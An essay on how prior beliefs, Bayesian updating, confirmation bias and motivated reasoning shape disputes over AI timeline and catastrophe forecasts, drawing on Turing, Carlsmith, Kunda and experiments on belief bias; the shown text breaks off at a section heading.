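# Prior Beliefs and Motivated Criticism in Disputes over AI Forecasts

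## Forecasts about machine intelligence and the suspicion of bias

Forecasts about machine intelligence are claims about when computers will match or exceed people at intellectual work, and what will happen to people if they do. People who argue over these forecasts often also argue about whether the other side weighed the evidence or simply wanted a particular answer. Both kinds of argument appear in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) that helped to found the field. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a human being in written conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. He then went through nine objections to the idea that machines could think.

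Turing named one of the objections "Heads in the Sand" and worded it on his opponents' behalf: "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that machines will never do it. He granted that hardly anyone says this so openly, but he thought the objection "affects most of us who think about it at all". He traced it to a wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and ideally that they are necessarily superior, since they could then never lose that position. He expected the wish to be strong in intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do and base their sense of superiority on it. He wrote that the objection was too slight to need a counterargument and that "consolation would be more appropriate", perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

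Turing did not explain all doubt this way. Many people told him that a machine would never do some particular thing, such as enjoy strawberries or learn from experience, and he attributed most of these claims to ordinary induction. People see thousands of machines in their lives, all of them ugly and good for one narrow purpose, and conclude that machines must be like that. Turing thought this was an honest mistake based on far too small a sample, and compared the doubters to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The paper therefore gives two explanations for the same doubt. Someone may disbelieve in thinking machines because the idea is unbearable or because no machine so far has looked anything like a mind, and would probably say much the same thing in either case.

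Turing was hardly neutral himself. He admitted he had no "very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view. His friend the logician Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to a later printing of the paper, called it "propaganda" for the idea that computers could behave intelligently. In the last of his nine replies, Turing described the statistical evidence for telepathy as overwhelming, though he confessed that he would very much like to discredit it. Few scientists would now agree with him about the evidence, which suggests that people can be wrong even when they believe something against their own wishes.

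### What the forecasts claim, and who accepts them

Today's disputed forecasts go well beyond a five-minute conversation. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) calls the boldest of them the "superintelligence perspective". People who hold this view expect AI systems to take over most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years, a feedback loop usually called recursive self-improvement. They expect the loop to produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and to transform the world very soon afterward. Williams finds these views among people who work on AI and AI safety, and in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which overlap and have long been interested in the subject.

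On November 10, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group under Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows things down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human researchers in the world without any AI. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. The group was persuaded by a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps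 80 percent of the speedup.

A person can accept the forecast dates and still doubt that such systems could escape human control. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, predicts in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". He also cites an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers in which, by his summary, the median respondent sees something like a 10 percent chance that the technology kills everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, has put the figure at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Mother Jones'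 *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats that timing as an outlier even among people who fear extinction, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

The doubters disagree with each other too. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and worries more about a few owners controlling everyone's information. Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism" and lists the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among its holders. These skeptics accept that AI is improving fast and see nothing in the human mind that a machine could not in principle copy, but they doubt that change will be as fast or as large as forecast. Williams is dismissive of people who still call present systems fancy autocomplete. Zvi Mowshowitz, who sides with the forecasters,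 draws nearly the same line between reasonable and unreasonable opinion in *The Three AI Pills* (2026). He calls it unreasonable to deny what AI can already do or to expect it to stop there, but he thinks someone can coherently, though wrongly, believe that AI will advance a great deal and still leave daily life recognizable.

Views among AI researchers vary just as widely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 103 AI researchers from early October 2026. About 22 percent said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists. Another 24 percent expected it within two years, and about 4 percent thought it impossible. Slightly more than half said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. With only 103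 respondents, the poll is weak evidence of how common each view is.

### Why the disputes stay open

Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment, but he died in 1954. The forecasts for 2027 involve a much shorter wait, but they may settle less than one would hope. No single outcome can refute a probability of 35 to 65 percent, and the AI Futures forecast no longer applies if governments or companies slow AI development. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to test. If a forecaster puts the risk at 10 percent, survival is the likely outcome and would not refute the forecast, while extinction would leave nobody to assess it.

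There are also few past cases to judge by. Nothing has yet overtaken people at every kind of thinking, so each side has to pick its own comparison. Williams points out that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Mowshowitz lists the shrinking intervals between the formation of the Earth, the first humans, agriculture, industry, computers and language models. Both lists are too short to establish which comparison is right. Narrower forecasts can be checked. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions) gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it happened in July of that year. The miss is evidence against those forecasters' judgment of how fast AI would progress in mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about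 whether AI could escape control.

Nearly everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and investors pushed them 17 percent above the offering price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) allows that the experts who sound the alarm may be right, spectacularly wrong, or exaggerating for "relevance or funding". The financial incentives are mixed, since a company that seems close to superintelligence attracts investors but also draws regulators if it seems dangerous. Some skeptics add that doomsday talk could lead to rules that favor the technology giants over smaller rivals.

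These interests also affect what evidence is available. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to produce their estimate, and Anthropic then redacted the most important data, saying competitors could use it. Outsiders who distrust the estimate cannot inspect the evidence themselves. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check because it needs the company's permission for access.

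Reputation is another possible source of bias. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are known above all for AI 2027, a scenario they published about a runaway feedback loop in that year. A critic who has spent years predicting that progress was about to stall also has a reputation at stake. Turing's remark about intellectual people applies to both, since a professional thinker may dislike the idea of being overtaken by machines and may also enjoy having predicted it.

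### Priors, likelihood ratios and updating

Probability theory offers a way to say what an honest response to evidence would look like. A prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before taking a new piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio says how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Updating means changing a probability in response to evidence, and Bayes' rule fixes the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of one in five becomes odds of 1 to 4:

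new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ana wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night. Based on the season, she gives rain a one in five chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She looks out and sees a wet street. The street is wet on 90 of every 100 mornings after rain, and on 15 of every 100 mornings without rain, because a cleaning truck comes by. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 15, which is 6, so her new odds are 6 to 4, a probability of 60 percent. Her neighbor Ben saw a forecast of clear skies the evening before and started at 1 to 99. Seeing the same wet street raises his odds to 6 to 99, a probability of a little under 6 percent. They agree on how strongly a wet street indicates rain, and neither has made a mistake, but their probabilities still differ widely.

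Much of the disagreement over the METR report depends on which of these quantities a person disputes. When Williams says that crazy things rarely happen, he is talking about the prior. Karthik Tadepalli, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), disputes the likelihood ratio. He points out that the report concerns the automation of AI research, while many people with later dates expect progress to stall at the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that beats experts at everything. The report is about equally probable whether they are right or wrong about that step, so the ratio is close to 1 and their odds should stay where they were. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that many of the people now moving their dates are correcting an earlier failure to update, since the companies had already described their own pace. The report contained little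 news for someone who had believed the companies.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved a long way. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, and by November everyone who wrote the update thought 2027 likely. The project's dates had not always moved in the same direction, but its spring revision had also brought them forward. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, an automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and cited Anthropic's growing revenue among its reasons. Whether these shifts were the right size depends on the likelihood ratios, which nobody can work out from the dates.

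### Four things that look alike from outside

If one person dismisses the METR report and another accepts it within the hour, either of them may simply hold a strong prior. Such a person had reasons for their view before the report came out, and gives the report the weight it deserves without changing their conclusion. A skeptic, for example, might raise their estimate from one chance in fifty to one in twenty and judge that the report justifies no larger change.

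Confirmation bias distorts how people update from their priors. It is the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A forecaster with this bias gives supporting evidence too high a likelihood ratio and may never see contrary evidence. He might, for example, save every story about an AI doing something people said it couldn't, and grow more confident as the file gets thicker, even if he hates what it seems to show. Kokotajlo told readers that he was "scared, sad, and angry" about 2027, so his forecast presumably did not come from wishing for what it describes. It could still reflect confirmation bias, though his dread is no evidence that it does.

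In motivated reasoning, a wish steers someone toward a particular conclusion, usually without their awareness. Psychologists have studied this and confirmation bias in experiments. The "heads in the sand" objection that Turing described is an example. A skeptic might read an unwelcome report until they find a flaw, then stop. The flaw may be real, but the skeptic would not have searched a welcome report in the same way. The wish can also be about something other than the predicted event, such as keeping a job or friends, or having been right, so a forecaster who dreads superintelligence can still be a motivated reasoner.

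Deliberate advocacy differs from all of this because the speaker knows what is going on. A campaigner might tell a colleague, "Privately I'd call it one in ten, but leave that out of the speech, because we need the votes." Her private estimate may be excellent, but the speech omits it and presents evidence chosen because it favors one side. If Gandy was right, Turing's paper was also advocacy, though unusually candid, since Turing told his readers which parts were conjecture.

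One person can do several of these things, and different ones can lead to the same number. Ben looked at the wet street, weighed it correctly and ended a little under 6 percent. A third neighbor might start at 1 to 16, refuse to look out of the window, and also end a little under 6 percent. Anyone who hears only their final numbers will think they were equally careful. Their stated reasons might help, but people can easily supply reasons afterward. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, set out to reveal the motivations of the critics they surveyed, but conceded that they could not in good faith say whether any given skeptic had an ulterior motive. Most observers of these disputes are in the same position, because they have an essay or an interview but no access to the thinking behind it. How well can an observer distinguish a strong prior from confirmation bias, motivated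 reasoning or deliberate advocacy using only what a person says and writes?

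## When a strong prior belief justifies resisting an argument

Someone with good reasons to doubt a conclusion can be justified in saying "I can't find the flaw, but I still don't believe it," even though the remark sounds like a refusal to listen and sometimes is one.

In *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning*, Kaplan (2009) interviewed ten undergraduates about three studies, one of which reported statistically significant evidence of extrasensory perception (ESP). All ten had taken introductory statistics. Nearly all found the ESP result unbelievable, and several looked for problems in the experiment's design, which none did unprompted for the other two studies. Two said they could find no flaws. One of these two, whom Kaplan calls Bradford, was bothered that he could not think of a rational explanation and asked to read what critics had written.

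Kaplan remarks that relying on a prior is reasonable if evidence supports it. Some of the objections she heard were less reasonable. One student complained that the subjects had chosen among only four pictures and film clips, and wanted thirty. Kaplan calculated that with thirty targets, 28 correct guesses in 450 would be as significant as the published result. That is a success rate of 6 percent, and some students wanted at least 45 percent before they would believe in ESP, so the thirty-target experiment would probably not have persuaded them either.

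### From 2 percent to 6, and from 6 to 83

Suppose a critic, Nora, gives a 2 percent chance to the claim that AI research will be automated by some stated date. A colleague shows her an argument for the claim, and she spends an evening checking it and finds no flaw. How much this should raise her estimate depends on how good she is at finding flaws. Suppose she finds none 90 times in 100 when the conclusion is true, and 30 times in 100 when it is false, because some bad arguments have flaws too subtle for her to notice. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, so her odds rise from 2:98 to 6:98, and her probability rises from 2 percent to just under 6 percent.

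So Nora can truthfully say that she found no flaw in the argument and that its conclusion is probably false, as long as she admits that the argument made some difference.

Suppose she then sees four more pieces of evidence of the same strength, each independent of the others (if she already knew whether the claim was true, seeing one piece would not make the next any more or less likely). Her probability should rise to about 16 percent, then 36, 62 and 83. If she is still at 2 percent after all five, she needs to explain why. Perhaps the pieces were weak. With a ratio of 1.1 each, all five together would bring her only to about 3 percent. Perhaps they were not independent. Five essays that all rely on the METR report are roughly one piece of evidence, and should leave her near 6 percent. She may also have seen strong evidence against the claim in the meantime, but then she should be able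 to name it. She can't justify staying at 2 percent by repeating that the claim is extraordinary, because that was her reason for starting there.

Believing a claim is also different from acting on it. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, gives a simple formula for the probability at which a person should start treating a claim as true:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

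If Nora thinks that ignoring a real danger would be 19 times as bad as preparing for an imaginary one, her threshold is 1 in 20, or 5 percent. After the single argument, her probability is above that threshold, though she still thinks the claim is almost certainly false. Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the two mistakes differently. MacCoun adds that this difference cannot excuse a disagreement about how strongly the evidence favors one side.

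### Moore's reply

The British philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known defense of rejecting an argument without refuting it. Skeptics had argued that nobody can know that a world exists outside the mind. Moore held up his hands and replied, in effect, that he was surer of having hands than of anything the skeptics had assumed. A critic can make the same kind of reply to an AI forecast.

1. If all the premises of this argument are true, then its conclusion is true.
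2. The conclusion is very probably false.
3. I am surer of that than I am that the premises are all true.
4. So at least one premise is probably false, although I can't say which.

The opponent will usually grant the first step, which is only that the argument is valid. (Many arguments about AI are not strictly valid. Their premises make the conclusion likely at most, so the error could also be in the inference.) The case for resisting depends mostly on the second step, which needs support from outside the argument. The third compares two degrees of confidence, and the fourth follows because nobody can consistently accept a valid argument's premises and deny its conclusion.

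If Nora is 98 percent sure that the conclusion of a valid argument is false, her doubts about the premises have to add up to at least 98 percent, or about 20 percent each if there are five premises and she doubts them equally. She can therefore think that every premise is probably true and still reject the conclusion, which explains why she can't point to the bad one. But if she gives each premise a probability of 95 percent, her doubts add up to only 25 percent, and she should give the conclusion a probability of at least 75 percent. It is worth asking anyone who makes Moore's reply to put a number on each premise.

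A strong prior belief doesn't justify rejecting an argument when little evidence supports the belief. Moore could be confident that he had hands because he could see them, but nobody has seen next year's AI laboratories. Nor does a strong prior belief justify rejecting an argument that explains why the usual grounds for doubt don't apply. For example, Turing's English children, who think that everybody speaks English, can't use their confidence to refute a traveler just back from Paris.

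Even when the reply succeeds, the doubter may have other beliefs that depend on the rejected premise. Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014) points out that parapsychologists produce experimental evidence for psychic powers about as easily as other scientists produce evidence for ordinary effects. Anyone who is sure that psychic powers don't exist must conclude that normal scientific methods can easily generate false results, and should trust other published findings less. Similarly, a critic who rejects a forecast because trends can't be extrapolated can't then extrapolate the slow growth of the past.

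### Judging a study by its result

Priors also affect how people judge the quality of evidence. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested this on scientists in two studies. In the first, Koehler gave 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them research reports of high or low quality. The students rated reports that agreed with their new beliefs as better research, and the gap was larger when the beliefs were strong. Because the issues were fictitious, the students probably had no personal stake in the answers.

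The second study surveyed people who already held firm views on parapsychology. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post by a writer on parapsychology, reports that Koehler mailed questionnaires to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics. About 74 parapsychologists (38 percent) and 39 skeptics (30 percent) replied. Each evaluated a hypothetical telepathy experiment, in which a "receiver" tries to identify what a distant "sender" is looking at. Koehler varied whether the experiment had found telepathy and how well the experimenters had randomized the targets, separated the two people and kept the judges blind. Respondents answered nine questions on a seven-point scale and then wrote comments. Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments whose results they agreed with.

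MacCoun found it intriguing that the effect was stronger among the skeptics. But the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and the 39 skeptics were divided among four versions of the report, with about ten for each. In their written comments, the skeptics criticized the well-designed experiment less than the bad one, while the parapsychologists criticized both equally. These results give little reason to think that skeptics are the more biased group. The main effect has more support. In a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) also found that beliefs swayed ratings of made-up results, particularly among psychological scientists.

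A surprising result is a reason to suspect the study that produced it, so these findings don't prove that scientists are irrational. Imagine 200 telepathy experiments, half of them careful and half sloppy. The sloppy ones report success 40 percent of the time whether or not telepathy exists. The careful ones report it 80 percent of the time if telepathy exists and 5 percent if it doesn't. A person who is sure that telepathy doesn't exist expects 40 successes from the sloppy experiments and 5 from the careful ones, so when she hears of a success, she is 89 percent confident that the work was sloppy. A believer expects 40 and 80, so he is 33 percent confident that it was. They agree on how often each kind of experiment reports success, and neither has reasoned badly. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, used a formal model to make a related point about voters: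 under certain conditions, what looks like selective perception is consistent with Bayes' rule.

This only partly excuses Koehler's respondents, who had a description of the methods in front of them. Whether an experimenter used blind judges doesn't depend on what the experiment found. The effect was smaller for specific, analytical questions than for overall judgments of quality, as one would expect if some of it came from reasonable guesses about what the report left out. But it still appeared on the specific questions, and that part looks more like bias.

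### Where the prior came from

The psychologist Keith Stanovich takes a similar view in his Quillette article *The Bias That Divides Us* (2019). Information is never perfectly reliable, so people have to judge its credibility, and it is usually rational to use prior beliefs to do so. Stanovich allows this for priors that rest on earlier evidence, but not for convictions, which people hold because of their values or general view of the world and would hold whatever the earlier evidence had been. Both kinds of belief can lead to the same estimate. Nora might give a forecast a 2 percent chance because she has followed a dozen announced dates for automating some job and seen nearly all of them slip. Someone else might give it the same chance because he finds it degrading that a machine could do science. If they both read the same surprising study, only Nora is entitled to discount it.

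An observer can ask what would have made the number different. Nora can answer that it would be higher if more of those dates had held. A person with a conviction will struggle to think of anything, or will name something that has already happened without changing his mind. The test can't always separate the two, because most people's priors mix evidence with temperament. A prior can also be based on evidence and still be badly wrong, as Turing thought was true of his doubters.

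Even a good prior can mislead a person who uses it twice. In the telepathy example, a reported success has a likelihood ratio of 120 to 45, or about 2.7, which already allows for half the laboratories being sloppy. If the skeptic decides, because of the result, that the study is 89 percent likely to be sloppy, and then recalculates the ratio with that figure, she gets about 1.2. She has counted her disbelief in both her starting odds and the ratio, and so has wrongly discounted most of the evidence.

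A cruder version of the mistake is to count the discounted study as new evidence for the prior belief. Nora reads a report that favors early automation, dismisses it as hype because of its conclusion, and then treats the hype as a further sign that the case for early automation is weak. If she halves her odds each time, five reports lower her probability from 2 percent to less than one in 1,500, although she has found nothing wrong with any of them. Charles Lord and his colleagues, who ran the best-known experiment on how people read evidence about capital punishment, thought this was their subjects' real failing. MacCoun quotes them as excusing the biased reading but not the readiness to use its product "to bolster the very theory or belief that initially 'justified' the processing bias".

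A forecaster might likewise dismiss a disappointing trial of AI tools by assuming the models were out of date, and later cite it as another failed attempt at debunking. A reader who finds a fault that doesn't depend on their prior belief, such as an arithmetic error, has good reason to give the study little weight. The study can even be evidence against its own conclusion if a true claim would have attracted better studies by now.

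### Two priors against AI forecasts

The most popular prior against forecasts of AI catastrophe is probably that predictions of the end of the world don't come true. It rests on evidence, since people have made such predictions for a very long time and all of them have failed. If a hundred have failed and nothing sets the next one apart, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a chance of about 1 in 100.

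The best objection is that anyone who counts successful predictions of human extinction will always find none, whether such predictions deserve a probability of one in ten or one in a million. Philosophers disagree about how much such a record can show, since one can reply that our survival would have been surprising if the danger had often been high. The objection also does not apply to failed predictions of famine or economic collapse, which would have left plenty of witnesses. A bad record on those predictions is evidence about people who predict disasters, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI research will be automated by a certain date. That forecast should be compared with other technology forecasts, which have been wrong in both directions. The superforecasters' forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad is one example of such an error.

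Another prior is a distrust of long chains of abstract argument. In a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen posted with qualified approval in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker complains that people who worry about AI start from a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones. The deduction, he writes, "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain". If an argument has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 11 percent.

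If a forecast depends on ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance, multiplying them gives about 11 percent, but only if the steps are independent. Often they aren't. AI systems that already write nearly all of a laboratory's code, for example, are much more likely to be able to run its experiments too. If the first step has an 80 percent chance and each of the other nine has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the total is about 50 percent. Almost any forecast can also be divided into steps. The prediction that people will still be doing most AI research in ten years requires automation to fail this year, next year, and so on. If the chance of that is 90 percent each year, the prediction has only a 35 percent chance of being right. A critic who distrusts a forecast because it has many steps needs to show that the steps are independent and that no other route leads to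 the same conclusion.

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) gives a better reason for distrust. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find employees who would accept a conclusion when given a valid argument for it. Alexander defended the employees. He had read unorthodox histories of the ancient world and found them convincing, then read the rebuttals and found those convincing too. He eventually decided that in this field, his being convinced by an argument was no evidence that its conclusion was true. If Nora finds no flaw 90 times in 100 whether or not the conclusion is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should not change her probability.

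This is a strong defense of the person who can't find the flaw, but it applies only to someone who really can't judge the arguments. A reader who can't tell good arguments about AI from bad ones shouldn't be impressed by the rebuttals either. A critic who publishes detailed objections to every forecast is claiming to be able to judge them, and so can't use this defense when a forecast survives the objections. People who follow the policy also keep whatever they believed beforehand. For most people that is conventional opinion, which may serve them well in ancient history but is less useful for a technology that did not exist ten years ago.

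### What a person should expect to believe later

Probability theory puts one more limit on a strong prior. Let H be the claim and E some evidence that may or may not turn up. H can be true together with E or true without it, and there is no third way, so

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is today's probability. The right side is the average of the probabilities the person would hold after seeing E and after failing to see it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. This is a case of the law of total expectation. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a LessWrong reference page, notes that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must therefore be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

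Nora thinks 20 out of 1,000 claims like this one are true. She would find no flaw in the arguments for 18 of those and for 294 of the 980 false ones, so when she finds no flaw, the probability that the claim is true is 18 out of 312, the 6 percent given earlier. In the other 688 cases she finds a flaw, and only 2 of those claims are true, so her probability falls to 0.3 percent. The weighted average of 6 percent and 0.3 percent is the 2 percent she started with. So if finding a flaw would have lowered her probability, finding none must raise it. A critic who looks for a flaw and finds none should therefore raise her probability at least slightly, unless finding a flaw wouldn't have changed it.

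The rule applies to one person's expectations about her own beliefs. Two people with different priors may each expect the evidence to persuade the other, and neither is being arrogant. Agranov and Detkova (2025), in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, found that their experimental subjects expected new information to pull people with different priors toward the subjects' own views.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) applied the rule to a pattern he had noticed in himself and others. When people try a new AI model, many become more worried about an existential catastrophe, even if the model is about as good as they expected. He thought that someone who can predict this reaction should already be more worried.

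Carlsmith notes that the rule allows someone to know which way their mind will probably move. Someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, is 99 percent sure of becoming more confident. The 1 percent chance of a huge fall in confidence balances the 99 percent chance of a small rise. In his AI example, someone thinks it 80 percent likely that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 42 percent. If they say 10 percent today because the whole thing still feels remote, they are ignoring their own forecast. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Katja Grace on that feeling: "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world".

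The average also limits how far anyone can expect their probability to move. Nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their probability will ever double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will grow tenfold. If Nora gave herself a 60 percent chance of ending up at 4 percent, those futures alone would contribute 2.4 points to the average, which is more than the 2 percent she claims to believe. By the same reasoning, she can give herself at most a 2.4 percent chance of ever reaching 83 percent. If she fully expects to see the five pieces of evidence that would take her there, her real probability was above 2 percent all along. This was roughly Mowshowitz's complaint about the people who moved their dates after the METR report.

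Some critics say they will worry once the academic journals do. Carlsmith asks how likely they think that is. If they see a 10 percent chance of a respected paper that would raise their probability of doom to 1 percent, their probability should already be at least one in a thousand. He applies the same reasoning to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99 percent has to think it less than 1 percent likely that they will ever fall to 99 percent. He also recalls a worried colleague saying in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. Experimental results can raise a person's probability of doom only if different results would have lowered it.

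Carlsmith's main example of the mistake is his own 2021 forecast. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65 percent. Together these implied that if he encountered such systems, he would be about 92 percent confident of surviving them. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5 percent estimate.

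An estimate can rise without exposing an earlier error, and not every skeptic should expect to become more skeptical. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace about a boat on a river. There is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8 percent. A mile downstream, a sign will tell them if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10 percent, even though they will probably survive. A skeptic who expects powerful AI to arrive and to turn out harmless is in a similar position, and can grow more worried for years without being inconsistent. But the rise has to be small. If the passengers raise their estimate to 50 percent when no sign appears, they either know something new about the waterfall or did not believe their first estimate.

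An outsider who sees only the two numbers often can't tell which it was. Carlsmith allows that people lose track of evidence that builds up slowly, such as other people's growing agreement, and that few had exact expectations to begin with. He also warns against using the rule to defend an old estimate. A critic who once said one in five million, and now finds 20 percent plausible, could argue that so large a change must be a mistake because her old estimate made it nearly impossible. Carlsmith thinks it more likely that the old estimate was far too low, and that she should say "oops" and use the new one.

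## How motivated reasoning works and what experiments show

Motivated reasoning requires a wish to reach a particular conclusion, whereas a critic can count her prior twice without one. The standard account of how such a wish affects belief is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which reviews several decades of experiments in social psychology.

Kunda's main claim is that people can't believe whatever they like. When people want to reach a conclusion, they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. They search their memory for facts and rules that help, and feel they have been fair because they don't notice that they would have remembered different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from other psychologists.

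In an experiment by Kunda and William Klein, people expected to play a history trivia game with a man, either as his partner or as his opponent, after he had earned a perfect score on sample questions. The future partners rated his ability more highly. The future opponents still judged him better than average, so they had not ignored the score, but they discounted it by supposing that the average student would also do well and that luck played a large part. Klein and Kunda had assigned the roles at random, so a difference in prior beliefs is unlikely to explain the result.

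People may be unable to believe what they want to when they have no information to support it. In most of the experiments Kunda reviews, people who expect to date or work with a stranger like that stranger more. In one exception, men who expected to date a woman knew little about her beyond her tastes in food and colors, and they rated her no more likable than did men who expected only a brief meeting. Kunda's explanation is that this information couldn't support a flattering judgment. A single negative result is weak evidence for that explanation, but if it is right, wishes could easily influence forecasts about AI, because each side can choose its own historical comparison and find respectable reasons for the choice.

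### From the question to the stopping point

A wish may influence a person's conclusion only by affecting which question he asks. Someone who would like to be outgoing asks himself "Am I extraverted?" and then tends to look for times when he was, because people ordinarily test an idea by looking for cases that fit it. In one experiment, people who were asked whether they were extraverted recalled more outgoing behavior, and judged themselves more outgoing, than people who were asked whether they were introverted.

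The question people ask about a claim can also set their standard of proof. Someone who welcomes the claim can ask "Can I believe this?" and say yes after finding one decent reason, while someone who dislikes it can ask "Must I believe this?" and say no after finding one decent objection. A skeptic who asks whether he must accept the 2027 forecast because of the METR report will correctly answer no, but he may still have avoided the question of how much the report should change his view.

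Motivation can also affect how people search their memories for evidence. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was, then asked both groups to recall their own past behavior. Those led to favor introversion were more likely to recall an introverted memory first, and they recalled more such memories. In a related experiment, people led to favor introversion also recalled these memories faster. Speed is harder to fake than a list of flattering memories, so this result is less likely to reflect a wish to impress the experimenter.

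Wanting a particular conclusion can also affect which rules people apply. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. Readers learn how reliable the witness is and how likely the car was to be green before any testimony. Most ignore this prior probability. When two researchers asked readers to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, the readers used it and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. Taking the prior probability into account is correct, but most readers did so only when they had a reason to want the resulting answer. Kunda notes that the role may simply have made them think harder.

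The last step is deciding when to stop. Kunda suggests that a motivated reader may ask one hostile question after another (is the method faulty, is the researcher incompetent, are the results weak?) until he finds a reason to reject the study. Suppose that each check has a 20 percent chance of wrongly failing a sound study, and that the checks are independent. A reader who makes one check will reject about 20 of 100 sound studies, while one who makes up to five, stopping at the first failure, will reject about 67. A reader who makes one check on welcome studies and up to five on unwelcome ones will therefore accept a much larger share of the sound studies he welcomes, even though each check is equally fair.

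In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked people to judge political arguments, told them to be objective, and timed them. Those with the strongest opinions and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50 percent longer on arguments against their own side than on arguments for it. The thoughts they wrote down afterward suggest that they spent most of the extra time criticizing those arguments.

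People do something similar with bad news about themselves. In two experiments from the 1980s, psychologists tested people for a made-up enzyme deficiency. Those who tested positive rated the deficiency as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than those who tested negative. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could prior beliefs. Kunda points out that college students tend to think they are healthier than average, and anyone who believes that has an honest reason to doubt a test that finds them ill.

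### The capital punishment experiment

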